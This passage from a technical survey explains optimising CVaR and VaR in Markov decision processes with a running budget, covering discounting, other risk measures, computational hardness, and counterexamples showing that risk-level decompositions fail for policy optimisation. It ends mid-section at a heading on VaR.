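We still have to check the other starting budgets. The best starting budget for a given policy is the VaR of its return, which for discrete rewards is one of the possible returns. Here the possible returns are 0, 3, 5, 8 and 13, so checking these five budgets is enough.

| Starting budget | After 0 | After 5 | Expected shortfall | Value at α = 0.5 |
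|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | Either | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Safe | Either | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Safe | Either | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | Gamble | Safe | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | Gamble | Gamble | 6.5 | 0 |

"Either" marks a tie. Once the player has met the target, no later choice can create a shortfall as long as rewards are non-negative, so the recursion assigns every action the same value. A sensible tie-break is the action with the higher mean.

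A poor starting budget can still lead to the best policy. In this example, every starting budget strictly between 6 and 11 does. With a budget of 9, the player again gambles after 0 and plays safe after 5. The expected shortfall is 3, so the formula gives only $9-3/0.5=3$, although the policy's CVaR is 4. In general, the formula's value at any budget $b$ is a lower bound on the CVaR of the policy that the recursion produces for that budget.

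### Searching over the starting budget

The recursion for $W$ does not depend on the level $\alpha$, so one backward pass works for every level and only the final search has to be repeated. In the coin example, starting budgets of 3, 8 and 13 have the values $3$, $8-2/\alpha$ and $13-6.5/\alpha$, so the player should always play safe when $\alpha$ is below 0.4, gamble only after a 0 when it is between 0.4 and 0.9, and always gamble when it is above 0.9.

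Searching over $b$ can be difficult when there are many possible returns. For a single policy, the formula is concave in $b$, so every local maximum is global. Taking the best policy at each $b$ destroys this property. In the coin example, the value rises to 3 at $b=3$, stays there until $b=6$, climbs to 4 at $b=8$ and then falls. A search that starts at $b=4$ and moves only if a small step improves the value will stay there and return the always-safe policy.

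Bäuerle and Ott note that the function to be searched in their cost version is generally not convex, but that its rate of change is bounded. If $b$ moves by $\delta$, the value changes by at most $(1+1/\alpha)\,\delta$, so a sufficiently fine grid is certain to come close to the optimum. The guarantee is weaker for rare outcomes. At $\alpha=0.01$, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 guarantees a value only within about 0.5 of the best. The search range is limited because the best target always lies between the smallest and largest possible returns.

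They test the method on a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8. Before each game, the gambler stakes any whole number of units up to the current capital. When the criterion is the average over the worst 87.7% of outcomes, the optimal policy stakes everything each time and ends with either 160 units or nothing. When it covers only the worst 2.5%, the optimal policy never bets. When it covers the worst 50.8%, the optimal policy averages about 12.3 units over those outcomes in 100,000 simulated runs, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for staking everything.

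The decision-maker starts with the best budget, and at each step looks up the action for the current state and budget, then subtracts the reward received from the budget. They must not optimise the budget again partway through, because a new search at the same $\alpha$ would bring back the time inconsistency of the coin example. Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a decision-maker could instead express risk aversion by choosing $b$ directly. This removes the outer search, and the plan stays optimal at every later step for the remaining budget. It suits someone with a natural target, such as a debt that the total must cover, better than someone who has only a percentage in mind.

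### Discounted returns

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the return is the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, $X=r+\gamma X'$. The shortfall then satisfies

$$(b-r-\gamma X')^+=\gamma\Big(\frac{b-r}{\gamma}-X'\Big)^+,$$

so the new budget is $(b-r)/\gamma$ and the recursion becomes

$$W_t(s,b)=\min_a\ \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}\Big(s',\,\frac{b-r(s,a,s')}{\gamma}\Big).$$

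Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remaining target in units of next-step reward. Suppose the target is 8, the first reward is 5 and $\gamma=0.8$. The remaining 3 becomes a target of $3/0.8=3.75$ at the next step. If the next reward is 3 with certainty, the shortfall is 0.75, which discounts to $0.8\times0.75=0.6$. The direct calculation gives the same result, as $8-5-0.8\times3=0.6$.

For an infinite horizon, Bäuerle and Ott show that repeating this recursion from the starting function $b^+$ converges to the smallest expected shortfall. Some optimal policy then uses only the state and the budget, not the step number. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and $\gamma=0.95$, for example, stopping after 200 steps lowers the return, and therefore its CVaR, by at most 0.007.

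The starting function matters because the recursion contains no reward term, so the zero function also satisfies it. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, prove that zero is the only bounded solution, whereas the true expected shortfall grows without limit as the budget rises. A computation that keeps its values bounded can therefore produce the useless zero solution, which is one reason they replace the final shortfall with per-step rewards.

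They also show that the budget can stay within a bounded range. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, every return lies between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the budget is above this range, no return can reach it, so minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the mean. If it is below, no shortfall is possible. A budget that leaves the range never re-enters it, so the decision-maker can replace it with the nearest boundary value without loss.

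### Quantiles

The same extra number works for VaR. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, start from the fact that a quantile and a probability carry the same information:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)>b\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \Pr(X\le b)<\alpha.$$

To find out whether any policy has a VaR above $b$, it is enough to minimise the probability that the return is $b$ or less. This is the same as maximising the probability of reaching the next possible return above $b$. The recursion is the one for expected shortfall with a different final value. Let $F_t(s,b)$ be the smallest probability that the remaining rewards total $b$ or less. Then $F_T(s,b)$ is 1 if $b\ge0$ and 0 otherwise, and

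$$F_t(s,b)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,F_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-r(s,a,s')\big).$$

The best VaR is the smallest possible return $b$ for which this minimum, computed from the start, is at least $\alpha$. The results for the coin example are as follows.

| Target b | Lowest probability of a return of b or less | After 0 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Safe | Either |
| 3 | ¼ | Gamble | Either |
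| 5 | ¼ | Gamble | Safe |
| 8 | ¾ | Either | Gamble |
| 13 | 1 | Either | Either |

At $\alpha=0.5$, the first target with a probability of at least one half is 8, so the best median is 8. The policy that achieves this median is in the row for 5, the next lower target. The policy in the row for 8 is chosen to exceed 8, which the player cannot do often enough, and following it gives a median of only 3 or 5. Xia and Pan prove that the next lower target always gives an optimal policy. That policy is deterministic and depends on the history only through the remaining budget.

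Checking every target takes too long when there are many possible returns. Xia and Pan's algorithm raises the target instead:

1. Choose any policy and compute the VaR of its return.
2. Use that VaR as the target, and find the policy with the smallest probability of a return at or below it.
3. If this probability is below $\alpha$, the new policy has a strictly higher VaR, so go back to the first step with the new policy. Otherwise the current policy is optimal.

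Suppose the player begins by always playing safe, which gives a median of 3. In the row for 3, gambling is better after a 0, and the two choices tie after a 5. If the player gambles in both cases, the median rises to 5. The row for 5 then gives the policy with a median of 8. No policy keeps the probability of 8 or less below one half, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm always stops, because the VaR rises strictly in every round and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. It may skip many targets, but each round still needs the augmented recursion and the full distribution of the current policy's return. The augmented state remains as large as before.

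Xia and Pan also consider the VaR of a single step's reward after the system has run for a long time, for example the power output of a wind farm in a typical hour. The state needs no budget here, because the budget is necessary only when the quantile refers to a sum that builds up over time. The probability that a typical reward is at most $b$ is the long-run share of steps with such a reward, so solving an ordinary average-cost MDP with a cost of 1 at those steps minimises it. If every stationary policy eventually visits all states and does not cycle, some deterministic policy is optimal among the stationary ones.

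### Other measures

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, apply the method to every risk measure of a total cost $C$ that has the form

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(C)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is one or more adjustable numbers. For rewards, the minimum becomes a maximum. In both cases the optimisation over $\theta$ has the same direction as the optimisation over policies, so the two can trade places. For each fixed $\theta$, the decision-maker carries the running total and solves an ordinary MDP. Chávez and Li prove that some non-randomised policy based on the state, the step number and the running total is optimal.

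The simplest case is a fixed utility function, which leaves nothing to search over afterwards. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solve it by adding the running total to the state, an idea they trace to work by David Kreps in 1977. Exponential utility does not need the running total. With discounting, a general utility function also requires a third component, the weight on the next reward. CVaR does not need this component because multiplying the budget and the return by the same factor multiplies the shortfall by that factor too.

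Another large family consists of the optimised certainty equivalents,

$$\max_\eta\big\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[u(X-\eta)]\big\},$$

where $u$ is a concave utility function. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024), in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, interpret $\eta$ as the part of an uncertain income that someone consumes today. CVaR results from setting $u(t)=-(-t)^+/\alpha$, and the entropic measure from $u(t)=(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$. Since $\eta$ and the past rewards enter only through their difference, they merge into a single budget, just as they do for CVaR.

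The mean minus a multiple of the variance also has the required form:

$$\mathbb{E}[X]-c\,\mathrm{Var}(X)=\max_m\ \mathbb{E}\big[X-c\,(X-m)^2\big],\qquad c>0.$$

The maximum over $m$ is at the mean of $X$. For a fixed $m$, the decision-maker can optimise the right-hand side by keeping a running total. If $c$ had the opposite sign, so that the decision-maker wanted more variance, the maximum over $m$ would become a minimum and the swap would no longer be valid in general.

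Some risk measures require a search over more than one number. Chávez and Li consider an adversary who may choose any distribution of the total cost within a fixed distance of the true one, measured by a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler. Their formula for the worst-case mean has two parameters. The first shifts the total cost and can be absorbed into it, as $b$ can. The second changes the shape of the function applied to the total, so each of its values requires a separate backward pass.

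The extra number does not have to be a sum. In flood control, the highest water level can matter more than the total over time. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, minimise the CVaR of the largest cost $Y$ along a path:

$$\min_u\Big\{u+\tfrac1\alpha\,\min_\pi\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[(Y-u)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here the extra number is the highest cost so far, $z$, which becomes $\max(z,c)$ after a new cost $c$. Costs of 3, 7 and 5 give running maxima of 3, 7 and 7. At the end, the cost to minimise is $(z-u)^+$. The threshold $u$ doesn't combine with the running maximum into one number, as a target does with a running total, so each $u$ needs its own backward pass. The results again apply to every level $\alpha$, and only thresholds between the lowest and highest possible costs need checking. Chapman and colleagues apply the method to two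 stormwater tanks joined by a valve, where excess water overflows into a sewer that also carries untreated waste.

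## How fast does exact computation grow with horizon, actions and states?

The budget turns the search for the best quantile or CVaR into ordinary dynamic programming on a larger table. The amount of work is roughly

$$T\times(\text{states}\times\text{budget levels})\times\text{actions}\times\text{possible next states}.$$

Maximising the mean needs no budget, so a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps has a table of 2,000 entries, one for each state and step. Each entry compares 10 actions, and each action averages over up to 100 next states, so there are at most $20 \times 100 \times 10 \times 100$, or 2 million, terms. A laptop adds these up in well under a second, although the problem has $10^{2000}$ deterministic Markovian policies. Exact computation becomes slow when any one factor in this product becomes very large.

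### State variables, actions and outcomes

A state usually combines several variables. If each of $d$ variables has $k$ levels, there are $k^d$ states. One reservoir with 100 water levels has 100 states, two reservoirs have 10,000 and four have 100 million.

The numbers of actions and outcomes multiply in the same way. Suppose the workshop owner has 20 machines instead of one. Each is good or worn, so there are $2^{20}$ states, about a million. The owner runs or services each machine, which gives about a million joint actions, and each state and action can lead to up to a million next states. One step of the recursion then has about $10^{18}$ terms. If a single mechanic can service only one machine per step, the number of actions falls to 21, but the numbers of states and outcomes stay the same.

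An owner who cares only about the mean faces a problem of the same size, but can sometimes split it by machine. If the machines wear independently and no constraint links them, the owner can solve 20 two-state problems instead, because the mean of the total is the sum of the separate means. Exponential utility allows the same split. CVaR does not, because whether a loss on one machine belongs to the worst outcomes depends on the losses on the other 19.

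### The remembered past

With static risk, the policy must also take past rewards into account. If it had to distinguish every history, a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps would have $(100\times10)^{20}=10^{60}$ sequences of states and actions. The running total of rewards takes far fewer values, at most 201 if each reward is a whole number from 0 to 10. The budget also needs at most 201 values, because the best target is a possible return and the shortfall is zero once the budget reaches zero. The table grows from 2,000 entries to 402,000 and the work from 2 million terms to about 400 million, which is still easy to compute.

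Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) show in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that if rewards are whole numbers no larger than $K$ in absolute value, each state needs at most $2KT+1$ reward totals over a horizon of $T$ steps. For other rewards, the number of totals can grow exponentially with $T$.

Whole-number rewards can still produce exponentially many totals if the rewards are large. Suppose the player can take or refuse a reward of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on. Every set of choices gives a different total, because the total's binary digits show which rewards the player took, so there are $2^T$ possible totals after $T$ steps. This doesn't contradict the count above, because the largest reward is $K=2^{T-1}$.

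Discounting has the same effect even when the reward at each step is only 0 or 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, every sequence of $T$ such rewards has a different discounted total, so there are again $2^T$ possible totals.

| Steps | State-action histories | Totals, rewards 0 to 10 | Totals, rewards 1, 2, 4, 8, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 51 | 32 |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 101 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 10⁶⁰ | 201 | 1,048,576 |
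| 40 | 10¹²⁰ | 401 | about 1.1 trillion |

Instead of remembering the past, an algorithm can store, for each state and step, every distribution of future returns that some policy can produce. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, do this for a smoothed quantile, which averages the quantiles in a narrow band just below $\alpha$. For each action, their recursion combines one stored distribution from every possible next state. With $A$ actions and $S$ next states, each with a list of $N$ distributions, the new list can have up to $A\,N^S$ entries. With only two states and two actions, a list can grow from 2 entries to 8, 128, 32,768 and then about 2 billion within five steps. In their ten-step experiment, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues capped the lists instead of running the exact algorithm.

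### Rounding the budget

When rewards are not small whole numbers, one can round them. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, analyse a scheme for returns between 0 and 1. They round every reward up to the next multiple of a chosen width $\eta$, so the budget moves on a grid of about $1/\eta$ cells. The decision-maker still collects the true rewards but subtracts the rounded ones from the budget. With $\eta=0.1$, a reward of 0.32 reduces a budget of 0.8 to 0.4 instead of 0.48.

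Rounding changes each reward by at most $\eta$, so it changes the total, and the expected shortfall below any target, by at most $T\eta$. The CVaR formula divides the shortfall by $\alpha$, which gives Wang and colleagues' bound:

$$\text{loss of CVaR}\ \le\ \frac{T\eta}{\alpha}.$$

With $T=20$, $\alpha=0.05$ and a permitted error of 0.01, the width must be $0.01\times0.05/20=0.000025$, which gives 40,000 cells. For 100 states and 20 steps, the table has 80 million entries. With 10 actions, filling it takes about $8\times10^{10}$ terms if the state, action and next state determine the reward. If the reward is random and can take any value on the grid, the calculation must also average over rewards. The count in Wang and colleagues' analysis is then proportional to $S^2AT/\eta^2$, which is about $3\times10^{15}$ here.

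Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proves the same bound for every return distribution, whether discrete, continuous or mixed. Chen also shows that restricting the starting budget to the grid adds no further error, because the best target for the rounded problem is a grid point.

This bound does not need the factor $1/\alpha$. Rounding up raises every possible total by between 0 and $T\eta$. CVaR never falls when every outcome improves, and subtracting a constant from the return subtracts the same constant from CVaR. A policy's true CVaR is therefore at most $T\eta$ below its CVaR in the rounded problem, at every level $\alpha$. The best CVaR in the rounded problem is at least as high as the best true CVaR, so the loss is at most $T\eta$. In the example, 2,000 cells are therefore enough. VaR has the same two properties, so the same limit holds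 for VaR.

Similar reasoning gives a tighter guarantee for the search over starting budgets when the returns are not rounded. Lowering the target by $\delta$ cannot increase the shortfall, so using a target $\delta$ below the best one worsens the objective by at most $\delta$. The larger factor in Bäuerle and Ott's bound, $1+1/\alpha$, also covers targets that are too high.

### Hard choices

Rounding gives up the exact answer, and complexity theory suggests that some loss of exactness is unavoidable. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length in digits. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed proof of "yes" is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every question in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most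 researchers believe none exists.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build an MDP that has a one-half probability of ending immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the player goes through the list and chooses to gain or lose each number. The variance is zero only if these gains and losses also total 0. For example, the player can reach 0 with 3, 5 and 8 by gaining 3 and 5 and losing 8, but no choice works with 3, 5 and 7. Any method that recognises when zero variance is possible therefore also solves the splitting problem. The argument holds for policies with full memory and for randomised ones.

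The difficulty here comes from long numbers. If the list has 20 numbers below 100, the running total has fewer than 4,000 possible values, and a table settles the question quickly. A list of 100 numbers with 30 digits each fits on a page or two, but the running total can have around $10^{30}$ possible values, and no computer could store the table. The augmented recursion is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits. Adding a digit to every reward makes the input slightly longer but the table about ten times larger.

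Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that trying to avoid the large table by using policies that don't depend on the total makes the problem harder. When the policy depends only on the step and the state, the question remains NP-hard even if every reward is −1, 0 or 1, so even a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is unlikely.

Their proof encodes the problem of deciding whether one assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The process picks a clause at random, or ends at once with a total of 0. If it picks a clause, the player chooses one of the clause's three conditions and receives 1 if it requires "true" and −1 if it requires "false". The process then moves to a state for that condition's variable, where the player chooses 1 or −1 and needs the opposite of the first reward to bring the total back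 to 0. A player who remembers the total can always choose correctly, but one who sees only the variable has to make the same choice there every time. For the second player, zero variance therefore requires a single assignment that satisfies every clause.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no pseudo-polynomial method for the general mean-variance problem, even when policies have full memory and rewards are small whole numbers. The set of achievable pairs of mean and variance need not be convex, so linear programming does not apply directly. They can solve the cases in which the variance must be zero or the mean must equal a given number. For the general problem, they approximate the smallest variance to within $\epsilon$, allowing an error of $\nu$ in the required mean. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, the largest reward, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\nu$.

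### Hard evaluation

Xia and Pan cite a 2007 proof by Benati and Rizzi that optimising VaR, a quantile, is NP-hard. Evaluating a single policy can also be hard. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues show that computing an exact quantile is PP-hard in an MDP with two states and one action, where only one policy exists.

PP is a class of yes-or-no questions about majorities. A typical one asks whether more than half of all sequences of $n$ coin tosses have some property that is easy to check for any one sequence. The number that have it may exceed half by only one sequence out of $2^n$, so no practical number of random trials can settle the question. PP contains all of NP. In the sense used here, a problem is PP-hard if a fast method for solving it, applied a polynomial number of times, would answer every question in PP in polynomial time.

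The proof uses a counting problem that Christoph Haase and Stefan Kiefer had already shown to be PP-complete. The problem is to determine whether at least $M$ subsets of a list of weights have a total weight no greater than some limit. At each step of the MDP, the process collects the next weight as a reward if a fair coin lands heads, so the return is the total weight of a random subset.

With weights of 2, 3 and 5, the eight equally likely totals are 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The quantile at $\alpha=4.5/8$ is 5, so at least five subsets weigh 5 or less. The quantile at $\alpha=5.5/8$ is 7, so fewer than six do. In general, for $n$ weights, at least $M$ subsets weigh no more than the limit exactly when the quantile at $\alpha=(M-\tfrac12)/2^n$ is no more than the limit.

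The theorem also covers the smoothed quantile, and this has a consequence for CVaR. If the band has width $\beta$, the smoothed quantile equals

$$\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)-(\alpha-\beta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha-\beta}(X)}{\beta}.$$

A fast exact method for CVaR would therefore give a fast exact method for the smoothed quantile, so exactly evaluating the CVaR of a total is also PP-hard.

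These results assume that rewards can differ from step to step and have many digits, and that the level $\alpha$ can be extremely precise. They do not imply that the 5% quantile is hard to compute when rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. For example, twenty whole-number weights of up to 100 have more than a million subsets but at most 2,001 different totals, and a table of those totals gives the whole distribution.

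### Where CVaR adds no complexity

Some problems need no budget. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives polynomial-time methods for two kinds of return common in software verification. In weighted reachability, the return is a single reward that depends on which target state the process reaches first. In mean payoff, the return is the long-run average reward per step.

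Rewards do not accumulate in weighted reachability, so the VaR must be the value of one of the targets, or zero if the process may never reach one. If the VaR is $t$, the remaining unknowns are the expected number of times the policy uses each action and the probability that the process ends at each target. Flow equations link these unknowns, since the expected flow into a state must leave it or end there. The worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes includes all the probability at targets worth less than $t$ and some of the probability at targets worth exactly $t$, so CVaR is linear in the unknowns once $t$ is fixed. Křetínský and Meggendorfer solve one linear program for each possible $t$.

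Mean payoff reduces to the same problem. With probability 1, the process eventually settles in a group of states that it never leaves, and rewards before that point do not affect the long-run average. Each group therefore acts like a target whose value is the best average that the policy can achieve inside it.

If CVaR is the only criterion, a deterministic policy that uses only the current state is optimal in both problems. Adding a requirement on the mean can make randomising necessary. Suppose one action pays 5 for certain and another pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Neither action alone gives both a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 over the worst 5%. Choosing the risky action with probability ¼ gives a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5. The linear programs can handle such combinations of mean and CVaR requirements, so the problem can still be solved in polynomial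 time.

The problem becomes NP-hard when the number of reward types, each with its own CVaR requirement, can grow with the size of the problem. In the example, both actions have a CVaR of 5 over the worst 20% of outcomes, but every mixture of them has a lower CVaR, and choosing each half the time gives 3.75. A required CVaR of 5 therefore forces the player to commit to one action. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use such forced choices to represent the true-or-false variables of a logic puzzle. For any fixed number of reward types, weighted reachability can still be solved in polynomial time.

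One can also turn a finite-horizon total into weighted reachability by making each combination of final state and running total a separate target, but the linear program is then as large as the augmented table.

### What hardness leaves open

The hard examples require an exact method to distinguish nearly equal totals. If the weights in the subset problem have 30 digits, two totals can differ by less than one part in $10^{29}$ of the largest possible total. When returns lie between 0 and 1, a grid of only about $T/\epsilon$ cells is enough to get a quantile or CVaR within $\epsilon$ of the best. If the transition probabilities are known, the running time is then polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps and in $1/\epsilon$. This is consistent with the hardness results, because an exact answer would require an $\epsilon$ smaller than the gap between neighbouring totals, which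 would again make the grid impossibly large.

Rounding the budget does not reduce the number of original states. Four reservoirs with 100 levels each have 100 million joint states, and dividing the budget into 2,000 cells brings the table to 200 billion entries per step.

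## Can a changing risk level replace the running total?

A budget table has to cover the totals the rewards could produce, so its size depends on the rewards and the horizon. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1. If the decision-maker could track a risk level instead of a budget, the same grid would work for every MDP, and a single table would seem to hold the best policy for every $\alpha$. Several CVaR algorithms published since 2015 rest on this idea, but for CVaR it works only for evaluating a policy, not for choosing one. It works for both purposes when the objective is VaR.

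### Dividing the worst outcomes among the next states

The idea starts from a formula that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler published in 2016. Suppose the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s')$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_q\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y(s')}(X\mid s'),\qquad y(s')=\frac{\alpha\,q(s')}{p(s')},$$

where the weights $q(s')$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and none exceeds $p(s')/\alpha$. The weight $q(s')$ is the proportion of the worst outcomes that pass through $s'$. These outcomes have a total probability of $\alpha q(s')$, so they make up a fraction $y(s')$ of everything that can happen after $s'$.

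Changing the risk level corrects the road calculation. Using the 50% level in both traffic conditions gave 21 instead of 18, because the slowest half of all journeys includes every busy one. The level in busy traffic should therefore be 1, which makes CVaR there the ordinary average, 50. Busy journeys make up a fifth of the slowest half, so the overall CVaR is $0.2\times50+0.8\times10=18$.

The formula also works for the best policy in the coin example, which gambles on 0 or 8 after a 0 and plays safe after a 5. If the two coin results are separate next states with equal weights, both risk levels are 0.5. The worst half of the gamble is 0 and the other branch always ends at 8, so the average is 4. No other choice of weights gives a lower value, so the formula gives 4, which is the policy's CVaR.

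### Value iteration over risk levels

Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned the formula into a recursion for choosing actions. For rewards and a finite horizon, it reads

$$V_t(s,y)=\max_a\min_q\sum_{s'}q(s')\Big[r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}\Big(s',\frac{y\,q(s')}{P(s'\mid s,a)}\Big)\Big],\qquad V_T=0.$$

The decision-maker starts at $y=\alpha$. After each transition, the weights that achieve the minimum supply the next risk level.

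The table can hold only some of the levels between 0 and 1, so the algorithm interpolates linearly between them, using $y\,V(s,y)$ rather than $V$. For a gamble on 0 or 8, for example, $y\,\mathrm{CVaR}_y$ is 0 up to $y=0.5$ and $8y-4$ above it, so three stored levels describe it exactly. The product is also convex, so the minimisation over $q$ becomes a linear program.

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a robot crossing a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles, using 21 risk levels. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot travelled slightly further on average and collided less often. The recursion also gives the correct value of 4 in the coin example, but these results do not establish that it is correct in general.

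### A promise of 4 when the best is 0

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single decision where the recursion fails. The decision-maker starts in state A or state B, each with probability one half. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the decision-maker chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

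At $\alpha=0.5$, the worst half of outcomes with the certain 0 is exactly the visits to A, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half includes all the losses of 50, which have probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 comes from outcomes of 10. Its CVaR is $(0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10)/0.5=-14$. Randomising between the two cannot beat the better one, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

Each state has probability one half, so the risk level in A equals the weight on A. The table shows the weighted average in the decomposition for several weights.

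| Weight on A, and level in A | Certain 0 | Gamble | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest over all weights | 0 | −14 | 4 |

The correct calculation finds the lowest value for each policy and then picks the better policy, which gives 0. The recursion picks the better action for each weight and then finds the lowest result, which gives 4. It has replaced

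$$\max_\pi\min_q\qquad\text{with}\qquad\min_q\max_\pi.$$

The second expression can be larger than the first, but never smaller, because it lets the decision-maker choose an action after seeing the adversary's weights. If the decision-maker chose the certain 0, the adversary would put all the weight on A. The recursion assumes that the decision-maker would then switch to the gamble, whose mean is 40. But the weights exist only in the calculation, so nobody can observe them, and the policy must be the same for all of them.

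A finer grid doesn't help, because every number in the table is already exact without interpolation. It only brings the computed value closer to 4. The budget method avoids the problem because it swaps the order of two maximisations.

The error can also lead to the wrong action. In a second example, $\alpha=0.5$ and the decision-maker reaches one of two states with equal probability, as before. The first state offers three actions, and the second yields 200.

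| Action in the first state | Rewards | CVaR in that state at level 0.5 | CVaR of the whole return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −600 (¼), 600 (¾) | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | −100 (½), 400 (½) | −100 | 50 |

The recursion divides the weight equally, so the level in the first state is 0.5. At that level, a₁ and a₂ are worth 0 and a₃ is worth −100, so the recursion chooses a₁ or a₂ and computes a value of $0.5\times0+0.5\times200=100$. The true CVaR is 0 for either of those actions and 50 for a₃. Hau and colleagues show that changing the rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that the error can occur at any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

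### What survives

Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct for a policy whose actions do not depend on the calculated risk level. Evaluating such a policy involves no later maximisation to exchange with the minimum, so the recursion is exact. According to Hau and colleagues, earlier work probably missed the error because the recursion fails only in optimisation.

The counterexample contradicts two theorems of Chow and colleagues and the claim that a faster version by Stanko and Macek (2019) is optimal. Chapman and colleagues (2019) and Ding and Feinberg (2022) use the same result, as do Jin and colleagues (2019), who apply it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Rigter and colleagues (2021) extended it without proof to problems with uncertain transition probabilities. Chapman and colleagues had already hinted in 2019 and 2022 that the exchange might fail.

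A similar decomposition of the entropic value-at-risk fails even for policy evaluation. This risk measure is the lowest mean an adversary can produce by choosing a distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $-\log\alpha$ from the true one. Ni and Lai (2022) proposed dividing it among the next states much as for CVaR. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 and $\alpha=0.75$, their formula gives one third, which is the CVaR, but the true value is about 0.14. The formula limits the adversary separately within each state, which rules out some distributions that the definition allows. Hau and colleagues derive a correct formula for evaluation, but it also fails for choosing a policy.

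### The evaluation gap

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to the evaluation of policies that depend on the risk level. They define the evaluation gap as the value that the recursion assigns to such a policy minus the CVaR of its actual return. The gap is never negative, so the recursion never underestimates that CVaR.

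In the example with three actions, the recursion's policy takes a₂ when the level in the first state is at most 0.5 and a₁ when it is higher. Starting from $\alpha=0.5$, the level stays at 0.5 and the decision-maker takes a₂. The worst half of the outcomes then consists of every visit to the first state, so the correct level there is 1. But at level 1 the policy would take a₁. No level matches the worst outcomes and also makes the policy take the action that led to them, so the recursion gives a value of 100 when the true value is 0.

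Godbout and Durand prove that the gap is zero exactly when it is possible to assign a risk level to every history that meets three conditions:

- The levels at the end pick out the worst outcomes of the whole return.
- At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by the true transition probabilities, equals the current level.
- At its assigned level, the policy takes the action that the history contains.

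A policy that ignores the level automatically meets the third condition. Some policies that use the level also have no gap, such as the one that takes a₃ at levels of 0.5 or more and a₂ below 0.5. The recursion values this policy at 50, which is its true CVaR and the best possible. The recursion can therefore represent the right policy here, but it selects another whose value it overestimates. It is not known whether every policy has a representation without a gap, and there is no known general way to detect a gap without first working out the worst outcomes of the whole return.

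The same example shows that no single policy is optimal for every $\alpha$. For each of three starting levels, the table gives the best action, the level in the first state that evaluates that action correctly, and the starting budget that leads to that action.

| α | Best action | Risk level in the first state | Starting budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | a₃ | 0.5 | 200 |
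| 0.75 | a₁ | 0.5 | 600 |

A deterministic policy based on the state and risk level would have to take three different actions at the same state and level. Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train a policy for one chosen $\alpha$, as they would with a budget. However, a single exact budget table works for every $\alpha$, and in this example its three starting budgets lead to the three correct actions.

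### Why the idea works for VaR

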